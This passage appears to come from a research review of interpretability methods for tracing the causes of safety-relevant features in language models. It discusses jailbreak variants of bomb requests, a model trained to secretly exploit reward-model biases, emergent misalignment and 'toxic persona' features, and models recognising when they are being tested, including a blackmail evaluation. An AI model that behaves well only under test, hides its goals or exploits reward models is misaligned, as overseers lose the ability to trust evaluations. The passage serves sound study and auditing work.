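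The study did not trace internal features, but the same problems seem likely when tracing them. If one MLP layer appears in every trace of a refusal feature, it may appear in traces of almost any feature, so a researcher should also trace some unrelated features for comparison. If the individual features differ from prompt to prompt, the rule may have to describe groups of features instead. For example, a request about bombs and one about poisons could activate few of the same early features but still lead to refusal through the same harmful-request features.

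Changing the attribution method can alter the resulting circuit more than changing the task does. Li and Subramani compared the circuits of heads and MLP layers that the two methods produced for the same task, and found an average overlap of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. Circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 when both came from integrated gradients. Traces of different prompts are therefore comparable only if they come from the same method, and the whole comparison is worth repeating with a second method to see which parts of the proposed rule still hold.

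## Testing a proposed cause

Two attribution methods can agree on a cause and both be wrong, because each only estimates how changing an earlier feature would affect the target feature. To test the proposed cause, a researcher has to change the earlier feature in the original model and measure the target feature's activation.

This test matters most for connections inferred from correlation. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, set single SAE features to zero to check predictions of how the model's confidence in its answer would change. When this had any effect, gradient predictions had the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases. Predictions from linear probes, which rely on how a feature's activation varies with the answer, had the right sign in 17% to 35%. That is worse than guessing, probably in part because a probe that uses only the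 last token predicts no change for a feature that is active only on earlier ones.

In one example, Gemma 2 9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature ranked first on observational evidence barely changed the probability of "Turkish", but removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example afterwards as an illustration. Their tests measured the effect on the model's answer. A later feature's total also depends on earlier activations, so the regression maps of Yin and colleagues need the same kind of removal test.

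### What to change and what to expect

In the four-node graph for the fireworks question, the danger feature's total was the sum of 1.2 from the explosives feature (which had an activation of 1.6), 0.2 from the token "fireworks" and −0.6 from an error node. The researcher should use these numbers to predict the effect of each change, and write the predictions down before running the model.

| Change | Predicted total for danger | Predicted activation |
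|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 + 0.2 − 0.6 = 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Explosives set to zero | 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 | 0 |
| Explosives halved | 0.6 + 0.2 − 0.6 = 0.2 | 0.2 |
| An unrelated feature of equal size set to zero | About 0.8 | About 0.8 |
| Explosives set to 1.6 in a soup recipe, where the total was −0.5 | −0.5 + 1.2 = 0.7 | 0.7 |

If the danger feature stays on without the explosives feature, either the explosives feature was unnecessary on that prompt or something replaced it. Halving the explosives feature's activation is a stricter test, because many wrong explanations predict that the danger feature's activation will fall, but few correctly predict by how much. The soup recipe tests whether the explosives feature can activate the danger feature in a new setting. If it doesn't, it could still be a cause, since it may work only together with another feature, such as one for requests.

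Lindsey and colleagues ran a switch-on test of this kind when they made Haiku refuse the disguised bomb request. Turning on the "make a bomb" feature also activated the features for harmful requests, which had been nearly inactive. Turning on features that respond to "bomb" in more general contexts, over a range of strengths, raised the probability of refusal to 6% at most. This suggests that refusal depends on recognising a request to make a bomb, not just the word "bomb".

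Related features like these are a strict control. Random features are easier to find, but their activations should at least be similar in size to the candidate's, since a large change to the residual stream can disturb many later features. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) paired features that respond to one word with random features whose average activations were within a factor of two of theirs. In 178 of 208 layers, ablating the single-word features lowered the word's logit significantly more than ablating the controls did.

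The researchers had chosen the features because their decoder directions resembled a token's embedding, and that resemblance might itself explain the effect. They therefore also compared these features with others that resembled an embedding equally well, and the difference remained significant in eight of nine cases. A researcher tracing a feature should likewise compare the candidate causes with alternatives that meet the same selection criterion equally well.

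Researchers can't confirm a proposed cause with the same prompts that led them to propose it. Guo and colleagues used 7,063 prompts to select features and a separate 1,755 to measure the effects of changing them. For a hypothesis about one prompt, the new set might contain a dozen similar requests and a dozen for which the hypothesis predicts no effect. Researchers should also decide on the feature labels and groups before the test, as Lindsey and colleagues did, since it is easy to find a grouping that fits results they have already seen.

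### What an intervention on a graph tests

Even setting a feature to zero takes some care with cross-layer transcoders, because subtracting its contribution at each layer as the model runs could count its effect twice. A feature at layer 1 writes to the MLP outputs of many layers, and the output at layer 3 may partly result from the output at layer 2.

Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, calculate what the MLP outputs in that range would be with the feature changed, and hold the outputs at those values. The original model then computes the remaining layers normally, except that its attention patterns stay fixed.

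This procedure guarantees that some predictions come true. Suppose a graph contains the path A → B → C. With attention fixed, A's direct effect on B is A's activation multiplied by a constant. If the range ends at B's layer, inhibiting A must lower B by the predicted amount. Ameisen and colleagues therefore say that the real test is whether C and the output also change as expected.

Someone who wants to explain B therefore can't rely on this test of the edge from A to B. A more informative test would be to change something earlier, such as a word in the prompt or a cause of A several layers back, let the model run without fixing any values, and read B's activation. If A and B both fall, the result supports the path, because B might not have fallen.

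Measuring the model's output also avoids this problem. On the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas", Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features they had found on a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) stresses that the researchers measured how these changes affected the original model's output, even though the features in the Dallas graph belong to the transcoder.

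Predicting an exact number can reveal gaps in an explanation that predicting only the direction of a change would miss. When Haiku added 36 + 59, suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 made it answer 98. The features for the rough size of the answer were mostly unaffected, and the last digit was 8, as it would be for 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. The experiment supports separate paths for the last digit and the rough size, but not a simple rule for what happens when the features for one digit are suppressed.

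### How well attribution graphs predicted the results

Case studies like these can't show how often graphs are right. Ameisen and colleagues therefore took 20 prompts, ablated every feature in each graph and recorded the effect on every later feature. They compared these effects with the influence between each pair of features in the graph, counting both direct and indirect paths. The rank correlation was 0.72. Features with a large predicted influence usually had a large measured one, and few had little or no effect.

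The comparison ignored the direction of each effect, so a graph that confused activation with inhibition would have scored just as well. Each ablation also covered three layers, starting at the feature's own, which guaranteed some of the agreement for targets in those layers. The 0.72 figure therefore somewhat overstates the agreement for the indirect effects that most need testing.

They also made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, then compared how the two models' internal activity shifted. One layer later, the shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These figures are consistent with the replacement model's shifts being the right size but in a somewhat wrong direction, because two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a squared difference of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4.

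The errors then compounded from layer to layer. The direction of the predicted shift gradually became less accurate, while its size could become badly wrong. The researchers suspect that the frozen normalization causes the error in size, because the original model rescales its residual stream after a change and the replacement does not. Larger dictionaries did not help, and did slightly worse on some measures.

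A graph is therefore more reliable about nearby causes than distant ones, and about the direction of an effect than its size. The path from "bomb" to refusal in Haiku has four links, so it is worth testing in short stretches as well as from end to end. In the published case studies, which were less strict, the researchers usually changed whole groups of features, tried several layer ranges and reported the one with the largest effect. Choosing the range on one set of prompts and measuring the effect on another would keep that choice from inflating the result.

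### When another cause takes over

Removing a real cause may have little effect because something else replaces it. Suppose the target's total is P + Q, where P is 1 and Q is a backup feature:

Q = max(0, 1 − P)

With P on, Q is 0 and the total is 1. Removing P raises Q to 1, so the total is still 1. Removing Q alone also leaves the total at 1, because Q was already 0. Only removing both lowers the total to 0.

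McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same for individual attention heads in several models, though the compensation was incomplete and varied widely. Refusal also has redundant causes. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found that some features that help produce it are inactive until earlier features are removed.

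A more recent explanation is that the compensating parts were already active before the intervention. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) asked four models whether statements were true or false. They found one or two neurons in each model that carried about half of the verdict, and gradually varied the signal in those neurons. Of 81 later neurons and other directions that the signal could reach, 68 responded roughly in proportion to it. Of these, 52 were counterweights, which opposed the signal in the unmodified model and opposed it less as it weakened.

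In a simple case, a neuron adds 3 to the verdict and its counterweight subtracts a third of whatever the neuron adds, for a total of 2. Removing the neuron also removes that subtraction, so the verdict falls by only 2, even though the neuron's direct contribution is 3. A graph would show edges of 3 and −1, while ablation measures the net effect, so a mismatch between the two doesn't necessarily mean the graph is wrong.

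These results come from one task and one token, and they concern neurons and similar directions, so they may not apply to the silent refusal features. But the two accounts are compatible. An SAE feature's total may respond smoothly to an earlier feature while the total is below the threshold, and the feature will seem to switch on suddenly once the total crosses it. Recording totals before and after an ablation would show whether the response is gradual or sudden.

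To look for redundancy, a researcher can ablate the proposed cause, list the features that then become active, and ablate those too. The effect of an ablation can depend on the SAE. After ablating a single-word feature, Cho and colleagues checked whether the word's rank among possible outputs, estimated at the same layer, stayed within about twice its original value. In Gemma 3 1B, the rank stayed within that limit for 91% of features from one family of SAEs and 68% from another. For SAEs trained on Llama-based models, the figure was 96% to 98%. If an ablation has little effect, the SAE may have divided one cause among several features, so it is worth repeating the test with a second SAE before dismissing the cause.

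### When something holds the feature off

Switching off a proposed cause can't lower a feature's activation if it is already zero. This is a problem when the question is why a feature failed to activate, as with Haiku's "can't answer" features.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays, Haiku apologised that it could find no record of him. In the graph, features for the chat format and for unfamiliar names directly activated the "can't answer" features. The unfamiliar-name features received input from the name's tokens and from a general feature for first names. Haiku therefore seems to decline by default, and a graph for this prompt doesn't show what would normally override that default.

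The researchers then asked the same question about Michael Jordan and traced the same "can't answer" features, which were now weaker or off. In the new graph, Jordan's name activated features for known people and known answers, and these inhibited the "can't answer" features. The inhibitors were off on the Batkin prompt, so the researchers could not have found them from that graph alone.

Suppose a "can't answer" feature activates when its total input exceeds zero, and that the chat format adds 1.0 to this input, an unfamiliar name adds 0.8, and a known answer subtracts 1.5.

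| Prompt | Change | Total | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | 1.0 + 0.8 = 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Jordan | None | 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 0 |
| Jordan | Format features off | −1.5 | 0 |
| Jordan | Known-answer features off | 1.0 | 1.0 |

On the Jordan prompt, switching off the format features seems to have no effect, although they are a cause of the feature's activation. Switching off the inhibitor activates the feature.

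Activating the known-answer features on the Batkin prompt made Haiku name an apparently random sport, such as chess. Inhibiting them on the Jordan prompt sometimes made it produce words that express uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical". Contrary to prediction, activating the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan prompt did not make Haiku decline to answer. Most of the effects also required changes much larger than the features' normal activations, and the researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

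The circuit did help explain a different kind of prompt. When the researchers asked Haiku for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he did not write. Several of the known-name and known-answer features from the Jordan prompt were weakly active. Inhibiting them increased the activity of the "can't answer" features and eventually made Haiku answer that it did not know. This is better evidence than another question about Jordan would be, because the researchers had not used this prompt to work out the circuit.

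Without a suitable pair of prompts, researchers could ablate active features one at a time and note which inactive features become active. Ameisen and colleagues suggest this as a possibility but do not report trying it. The method would miss a feature that either of two inhibitors can suppress alone.

### Pushes the model would never meet

Researchers often have to push a feature's activation far beyond its normal range to get a visible effect. Ameisen and colleagues usually inhibited features by reversing the sign of their activations, which gives negative values that never occur naturally. In one experiment they needed a factor of −5. They suspect this is because each group of features captures only part of the model's mechanism, so a stronger push makes up for the parts they didn't change. That may be right, but a strong push can also produce the expected result through a mechanism the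 model never uses on its own.

Suppose a feature never exceeds 2 on real text, and a neuron that computes

max(0, feature − 5)

feeds the target. On real text the neuron is always off. If a researcher sets the feature to 10, the neuron adds 5 and the target switches on. The test seems to confirm a cause that has never had any effect.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, point to circuit studies that multiplied features by up to 15. They also show that small changes can create unnatural states. If a model's natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both possible. Copying one coordinate from each gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. Many such departures are harmless because they don't affect what later layers compute, but others activate hidden pathways.

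Even ablation can be an oversized push. Ahmad and colleagues measure each change on a scale where +1 is a neuron's natural value on a prompt, −1 is its value on a matched prompt with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between:

dose = 2 × (midpoint − new value) / (value on the matched prompt − natural value)

Suppose a neuron has a value of 3 on a true statement and 5 on a matched false one, so the midpoint is 4. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of 2 × (4 − 0) / (5 − 3) = 4. This ablation makes the neuron's signal four times as strong instead of removing it. Setting the neuron to 4 would remove the signal. SAE features are less prone to this problem because their normal value is zero on most text. If a feature has a value of 2 on one prompt and 0 on the matched one, setting it to zero gives a dose of −1.

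In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models to find out how often a test succeeds for the wrong reason. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, but an unnatural intervention could activate them. On a pronoun task, two possible safeguards did worse than chance at identifying the successes that depended on a planted pathway. Both measured how far an intervention moved the model's activations from their usual values.

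Liu and Chen got better results with another check. They reran each intervention while keeping every later neuron within its range on ordinary prompts with the same answer, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. When the pathway drove individual neurons outside their usual range, this check ranked a false success above a genuine one 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and task. The check was unreliable in most models when the neurons stayed in range and only their combination was unusual.

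Methods that search for the most effective intervention were especially likely to find the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of one such method's successes depended mainly on these pathways, provided that individual neurons left their usual range. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed signs of the problem. About 30% did in one setting with Qwen2.5-7B, where the researchers had deliberately excluded the directions that normally carry the answer.

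Hidden pathways may be uncommon in ordinary tests, but an extreme intervention or a long search for the strongest effect makes them more likely. The safest way to test switching a feature on is to give it an activation it had on a real prompt. If only a larger value produces the effect, the researcher should report the smallest one that does and compare it with the feature's natural maximum. In the bomb jailbreak, the "make a bomb" feature had to be set to ten times its activation later in the same answer before the model refused, which weakens the evidence that the feature can cause refusal at its natural strength.

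### A model trained to exploit reward models

Lindsey and colleagues applied most of these methods to a model with a hidden goal. Other researchers at Anthropic had trained it on fictional documents about a study of reward models, which score answers during training. According to the documents, reward models have odd preferences, such as for recipes that contain chocolate or poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Further training rewarded the model for satisfying some of these preferences and penalised it for mentioning them. The model then began to satisfy other preferences that it had never been rewarded for satisfying.

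The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on this model, using ordinary text and the fictional documents but no chats. One feature was active almost exclusively on text about the study or its biases. Someone who saw only these examples would label it "reward-model biases" and expect it to be active when a user brings up the subject and inactive when a user asks for a one-line poem.

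To test whether chat formatting activated a feature, researchers gave the model 100 short questions and statements, with and without the formatting. The feature was active on all 100 with the formatting and on only one without it. Because the texts were otherwise identical, the difference must come from the format and not the subject. Five related features showed the same pattern to varying degrees, with each active on 19% to 100% of the formatted prompts and at most 3% of the unformatted ones.

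The label was accurate for the documents but missed the inputs that mattered most for safety, which were not in the transcoder's training text. A monitor that used the feature to detect discussion of reward models would have flagged every conversation.

The researchers next examined an attribution graph for the extra verse the model wrote after a one-line poem. The bias features received most of their input from features for the chat format and for AI. Together, the bias features and features for poetry activated features for adding something to a finished text, which led the model to begin "And now". The researchers then suppressed all the bias features on this prompt and two others.

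| Request | Behaviour | Before | After suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-line poem | Adds a verse about the poem | About 48% | About 12% |
| Top law schools | Tells the user to call 9-1-1 | 42% | 6% |
| Top law schools | Urges the user to vote | 56% | 0% |
| Best ingredient for soup | Recommends chocolate | Yes | No, says "vegetables" |

The law-school figures come from 50 sampled answers. The soup result is less clear because the graph showed stronger paths to "chocolate" that bypassed the bias features. Further training had apparently also created a direct tendency to recommend chocolate in recipes. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer, so they contributed to it but were not the main cause.

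The fall from 48% to 12% is good evidence about what the bias features do, but not about what activates them. The strongest evidence for what activates them is the comparison with and without chat formatting. One direct test of the internal path would be to suppress the early chat-format features and check whether the bias features become less active. Another would be to activate the chat-format features on unformatted text and check whether the bias features become more active. The published experiments include neither test.

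Of the four claims about a feature's causes, the evidence fully supports the claim that the activating inputs are known. They include both chats and documents about the study. The evidence partly supports the claim that a path to the feature has been traced. The graphs identify the features that feed into the bias features, but they hold attention fixed, and nobody has tested the link by intervening on it.

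There is strong evidence that chat formatting activates the main bias feature in this model, but only for a narrow range of prompts. If the 100 prompts were a random sample of short chats, we could be 95% confident that the rule holds for at least 97% of short chats. The researchers did not test long conversations or unusual system prompts, so the rule may not hold for those.

The rule is incomplete as it stands, because documents about the study activate the feature without any chat formatting. The only unformatted prompt that activated the feature was "Write a poem about a rainy day in Paris", which is related to one of the biases but doesn't mention the study or reward models.

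## Safety-relevant features whose causes remain unknown

The bias features in the reward-model experiment are among the best-traced safety-relevant features. In the five cases below, researchers can detect a safety-relevant feature or direction, and have usually steered with it or a closely related one, but they don't know which internal steps activate it.

### A refusal that leads back to error nodes

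Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitalisation. Haiku refused, and refusal features were active on the tokens that open its turn. The researchers tried to trace these features back to the request, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, which have no causes of their own in the graph. This did not surprise them, because the text was very different from ordinary prompts, so the transcoder was likely to reproduce the model's activity on it poorly. Something in the request had evidently triggered the refusal, but the transcoder's features did not capture it.

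In April 2025, Chen and Lindsey at Anthropic described Haiku refusing another request, which asked how to make a bomb but put spaces between the letters of "bomb". The graph began much like the one for a direct request. Features for the separate letters activated features for bombs, which activated features for harmful requests and then refusal. But the graph contained no features specifically about making a bomb, which had been essential to refusing the direct request.

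If that step played no part, the word "make" shouldn't matter. When the researchers replaced it with "detect", Haiku still refused and wrongly implied that the user had asked about creating explosives. The table combines this result with Haiku's answers to other versions of the two questions.

| How the prompt gave the word "bomb" | How to make one | How to detect one |
|---|---|---|
| Written normally | Refused | Answered |
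| With spaces between the letters | Refused | Refused |
| As the first letters of other words | Began to comply | Answered |

The researchers had expected the version with spaces to bring Haiku closer to complying, but it made Haiku refuse more readily. The bomb features can't explain this, because the main one was more active on the plain question about detecting a bomb, which Haiku answered. Tracing back from the early harmful-request features led mostly to error nodes. The researchers speculated that the separated letters resemble jailbreaks that Haiku had learned to refuse, but they found no feature for obscured text to support this.

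The cause of the word "creating" in Haiku's reply is better understood. Strongly suppressing the refusal features made Haiku write "bomb detection" instead, which was what the user had asked about. Haiku apparently used a verb that suited the refusal it had already begun. This explains the mistaken wording but not why Haiku began to refuse.

Labels based on a public text collection would have hidden the discovery. Judging by their activations in that collection, some features in the graph seemed to be about making bombs. One of them reached 89% of its highest activation in the collection on "How to make a bomb", but 112% on a request for a meme about a bomb emoji and 115% on a username containing "bombay". If these features had been wrongly labeled as being about making bombs, the graph would have seemed to contain the missing step.

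### Questions about the model itself

Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet four questions about itself, including "How do you feel?" and "What's going on in your head?" They listed the features most active across the four questions, leaving out those also active on a question about the weather. One represented people who say "I'm fine" without meaning it. Others represented entrapment, ghosts and souls, fictional characters who realise they are fictional, and an AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. The list also included more ordinary features, such as those for first-person pronouns and employees in service jobs.

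The researchers reported no steering results for these features. They clamped a related feature, which is active on dialogue and on mentions of assistants, to minus two times its maximum activation. Claude then described itself as a person when asked who it was. That feature therefore seems to help maintain the assistant persona, but this doesn't explain why a feature for entrapment is active during a question about feelings.

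Several explanations fit the list. Claude may have learned what an AI assistant is partly from fiction about robots, so its representation of itself may include ideas from those stories. It may also be about to output a denial that it has emotions, which would require it to represent emotions. Templeton and colleagues mention this possibility, and warn that a feature for dangerous AI does not imply malicious goals. The features may instead activate on the question regardless of who answers it, because people in the training text rarely ask a machine how it feels except in fiction.

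The weather question can't separate these explanations because it isn't about feelings or about Claude. Asking how a nurse feels would show whether the subject of feelings alone is enough to activate the features. Putting the original questions to a human character in a dialogue, and then to a fictional robot, would show whether activation depends on who is answering.

The trace stopped there because the SAEs covered only the model's middle layer. Templeton and colleagues proposed future work on the features that activate on questions about Claude's goals, values and subjective experience. No one appears to have published a trace of the features they found.

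### The "toxic persona" feature

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the features behind it at OpenAI. They used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o's middle layer, and proceeded as follows:

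1. Run the original and the misaligned models on 44 prompts, and find the 1,000 features whose average activation increased most.
2. Steer the original model with each of these features, and keep the ten that produced the most misalignment without making the answers incoherent.
3. Steer the misaligned models away from these features, and check whether their behaviour improves.

The most effective feature was the "toxic persona" feature. Increasing its activation made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and steering misaligned models away from it suppressed their misbehaviour. It was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, and was also strongly active in chats on jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a persona.

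One question about this feature is why training on bad code or bad advice makes it more active. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned many personas from its original training text, and that a toxic one makes bad advice more likely. Fine-tuning on bad advice therefore strengthens that persona, which also affects answers on other subjects. A separate question is how a particular prompt activates the feature in the fine-tuned model, which the researchers addressed only with examples. The tokens on which the feature is active have no obvious connection with toxicity, because the feature seems to represent a property of a long passage. The researchers wrote that understanding how such features interact with the model's inputs may require investigating circuits.

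#### Replication in open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, after which 17% to 35% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. Fine-tuning made features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and manipulation more active, and features for refusal and the assistant's identity less active.

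The researchers then steered with about 30 features per model, chosen for labels that seemed relevant. About a fifth of these produced misalignment. The strongest, a Gemma 3 27B feature for jailbreaks that ask for an "evil" assistant, made 62% of answers misaligned. Fine-tuning made 35% misaligned, so steering with this feature doesn't simply recreate what fine-tuning did.

For three of the models, they also steered with 50 random features from among those whose activation had changed most.

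| Model | Average misalignment, chosen features | Average misalignment, random features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |

The content of the features therefore mattered. However, a large increase in a feature's activation after fine-tuning did not predict a large steering effect.

#### From the feature to its training data

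Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for those that most activated the misalignment features, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful uses of power. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on the same content did after a language model rewrote it as questions and answers. A document that activates one of these features may therefore do little to strengthen it in training.

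*Concept Influence* (2026) also traces traits such as "evil" back to the training data, combining directions for the traits with gradients to find the fine-tuning examples responsible. OpenAI's later work addresses other parts of the problem. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) used attribution to connect SAE features with a model's misaligned text. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* finds that several of the features whose activation fell most after training on bad advice represent helpful-assistant personas and promote aligned behaviour. Some of these features might normally inhibit the toxic persona, or their fall and the toxic persona's rise might have a common cause earlier in the model. Tracing the features upstream could distinguish these possibilities.

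The best evidence about the role of such directions in training comes from Drake and Eberstadt's experiments in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). In one, they removed a persona direction from the activations throughout fine-tuning. Broad misalignment fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they removed a random direction instead, and the model still learned the narrow coding task. But in another experiment, steering a model away from the direction during training raised misalignment from about 24% to about 51%. This fits an earlier finding that steering towards a bad trait during training can remove the pressure to learn it, since steering away would then increase that pressure.

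*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) comes closest to an upstream trace, with a misalignment direction as the target. For 50 prompts, it averages the residual stream over an aligned and a misaligned answer, and takes the difference between the two averages as the direction. According to the paper, this direction may partly reflect the answers' content or style. Even a successful trace from it would not show what activates OpenAI's feature, because that feature comes from a different model and represents a more specific concept.

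### Representations of being tested

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model said too often that it might be in a test. In assessments of its own models in 2025 and 2026, Anthropic also reported internal representations of being tested, sometimes when the model had not mentioned a test.

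For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers obtained these representations by taking the difference, at every layer, between the model's activations on two matched prompts, only one of which said that the model was being tested. They then used these differences to steer the model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues reanalysed the results in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). On three safety tests where Opus had shown signs of awareness that it was being tested, steering away from "testing" reduced both its remarks about tests and the internal signs of this awareness.

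Steering can also change behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) steered an open model with 8 billion parameters and raised or lowered the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points. The model became safer when steered towards "deployment" and less safe when steered towards "evaluation", the opposite of what you would expect from a model that behaves well only when it detects a test.

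Less is known about what activates these representations. In a small SAE experiment with Gemma 3 1B, the same paper found features for formatting but no clear feature for being tested. That would make sense if a small model detects tests by their layout, such as a question followed by four lettered options. But *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that larger models rely more on context. It also used integrated gradients to suppress the formatting cues inside models, which is a first step towards tracing the representations back to their causes.

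The effect of context is much harder to trace. In Anthropic's blackmail test, which uses a scenario like the one in the study of desperation features, a response can run to thousands of tokens. The convenient affair, the planned shutdown and the easy access to news of both might each suggest that the scene is artificial, and attention could combine these cues at many points. No published work appears to have traced a frontier model's representation of being tested back through earlier features.

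### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the unspoken signs of awareness in Opus with a natural language autoencoder, or NLA, which describes an activation in ordinary language. It consists of two language models, both of which begin as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives one activation vector and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the vector. Reinforcement learning trains both to minimise

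error = ‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original activation and ĥ is the reconstruction. Before this stage, the researchers trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. The NLAs then explained about 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and after reinforcement learning they explained 60% to 80%.

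An NLA needs no list of features, so it can describe concepts for which an SAE has no feature. In the blackmail test, Opus did nothing wrong and did not mention a test, but one NLA description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The researchers ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as test-aware if any description indicated awareness of a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as test-aware, and in seven of those ten Opus never mentioned a test. Only two of 50 internal coding sessions counted as test-aware, and both were about designing evaluations.

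#### What a description leaves out

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes what one activation contains, but not how the model computed it. The researchers say that NLAs can't show how representations combine across layers or which algorithm a model uses. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* makes the same distinction in its title. If a description mentions a test, a researcher still has to find out which words suggested a test and which heads and layers carried that information.

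However, a description can suggest where to look. In one transcript, a user asked Opus to solve a sum with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The correct answer was 491, and Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. NLA descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out the answer before using the tool and later looked back at its own result. The researchers then built an attribution graph, which showed features for "ends with 91" on the original problem and showed that Opus attended more strongly to its own answer than to the tool's.

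In another case, the descriptions helped researchers find a cause in the training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they later found such examples.

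#### Results in an audit

The researchers also tested whether NLAs help an AI agent audit a model with a hidden goal. The target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained, like the one in the previous section, to exploit the supposed biases of reward models. An agent succeeded if it established that the model had learned about these biases as a documented phenomenon.

Agents with an NLA could succeed without access to the model's training data, even though the NLA's training text did not include the fictional documents about the biases. A typical agent asked the model for a recipe, noticed the added chocolate and found NLA descriptions mentioning known reward-model biases. These descriptions were most common on the token that opens the assistant's turn, where Lindsey and colleagues had often found the bias features active. SAEs trained on similarly general text did not reliably help, because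 they had features for individual biases but not for the idea that connects them.

NLAs gave agents no further advantage when the agents could search the original training corpus, where they often found the fictional documents almost immediately. NLAs also did not significantly increase the number of biases that agents found. Results depended on the layer too, since an NLA trained at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

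#### Errors in the descriptions

NLAs often make false statements about the text. For a passage on Korean historical records, for instance, one named a source that the passage did not mention. Broad themes were more often correct than details, and true statements were more likely to recur across neighbouring tokens. The rate of false statements stayed roughly the same throughout training.

These checks cover only statements about the text, which anyone can compare with the original. Statements about what the model believes matter most for safety, but there is no text to compare them with. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it could also infer something that the activation did not contain. For example, if an activation represents a shutdown notice and an affair, the verbalizer might infer on its own that the scene is a test.

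The researchers partly addressed this by editing descriptions and using the reconstructor to turn the edits into steering vectors. They gave Opus a system prompt that rewarded even numbers and then asked for an odd one. Opus usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a vector that increased odd answers more than a random vector did. This supports the claim that the description matched something Opus was using. A similar edit to the planned rhyme in a poem worked only about half the time.

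A later paper, *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026), tries to reduce the errors by training on the whole range of activations that fit a description. Judging a description by a single reconstruction ignores useful information. Suppose one description implies that a number is either −1 or 1, with equal probability, and another implies a bell curve around 0 with a variance of 1. The best single guess for both is 0, with an average squared error of 1, so training rewards the descriptions equally although they mean different things. In Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, the new method limited the growth of false statements during training. In Anthropic's models, the rate of false statements had stayed flat without it. The difference may come from the models or from how the two teams trained their NLAs.

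In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave NLAs activations from several layers and tokens at once. This and other changes reduced false claims and improved results on auditing tasks, such as finding out whether a hint had misled a model. They also found that long training can make NLAs worse at some of these tasks, so an accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a useful description.

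### A probe for a hidden backdoor

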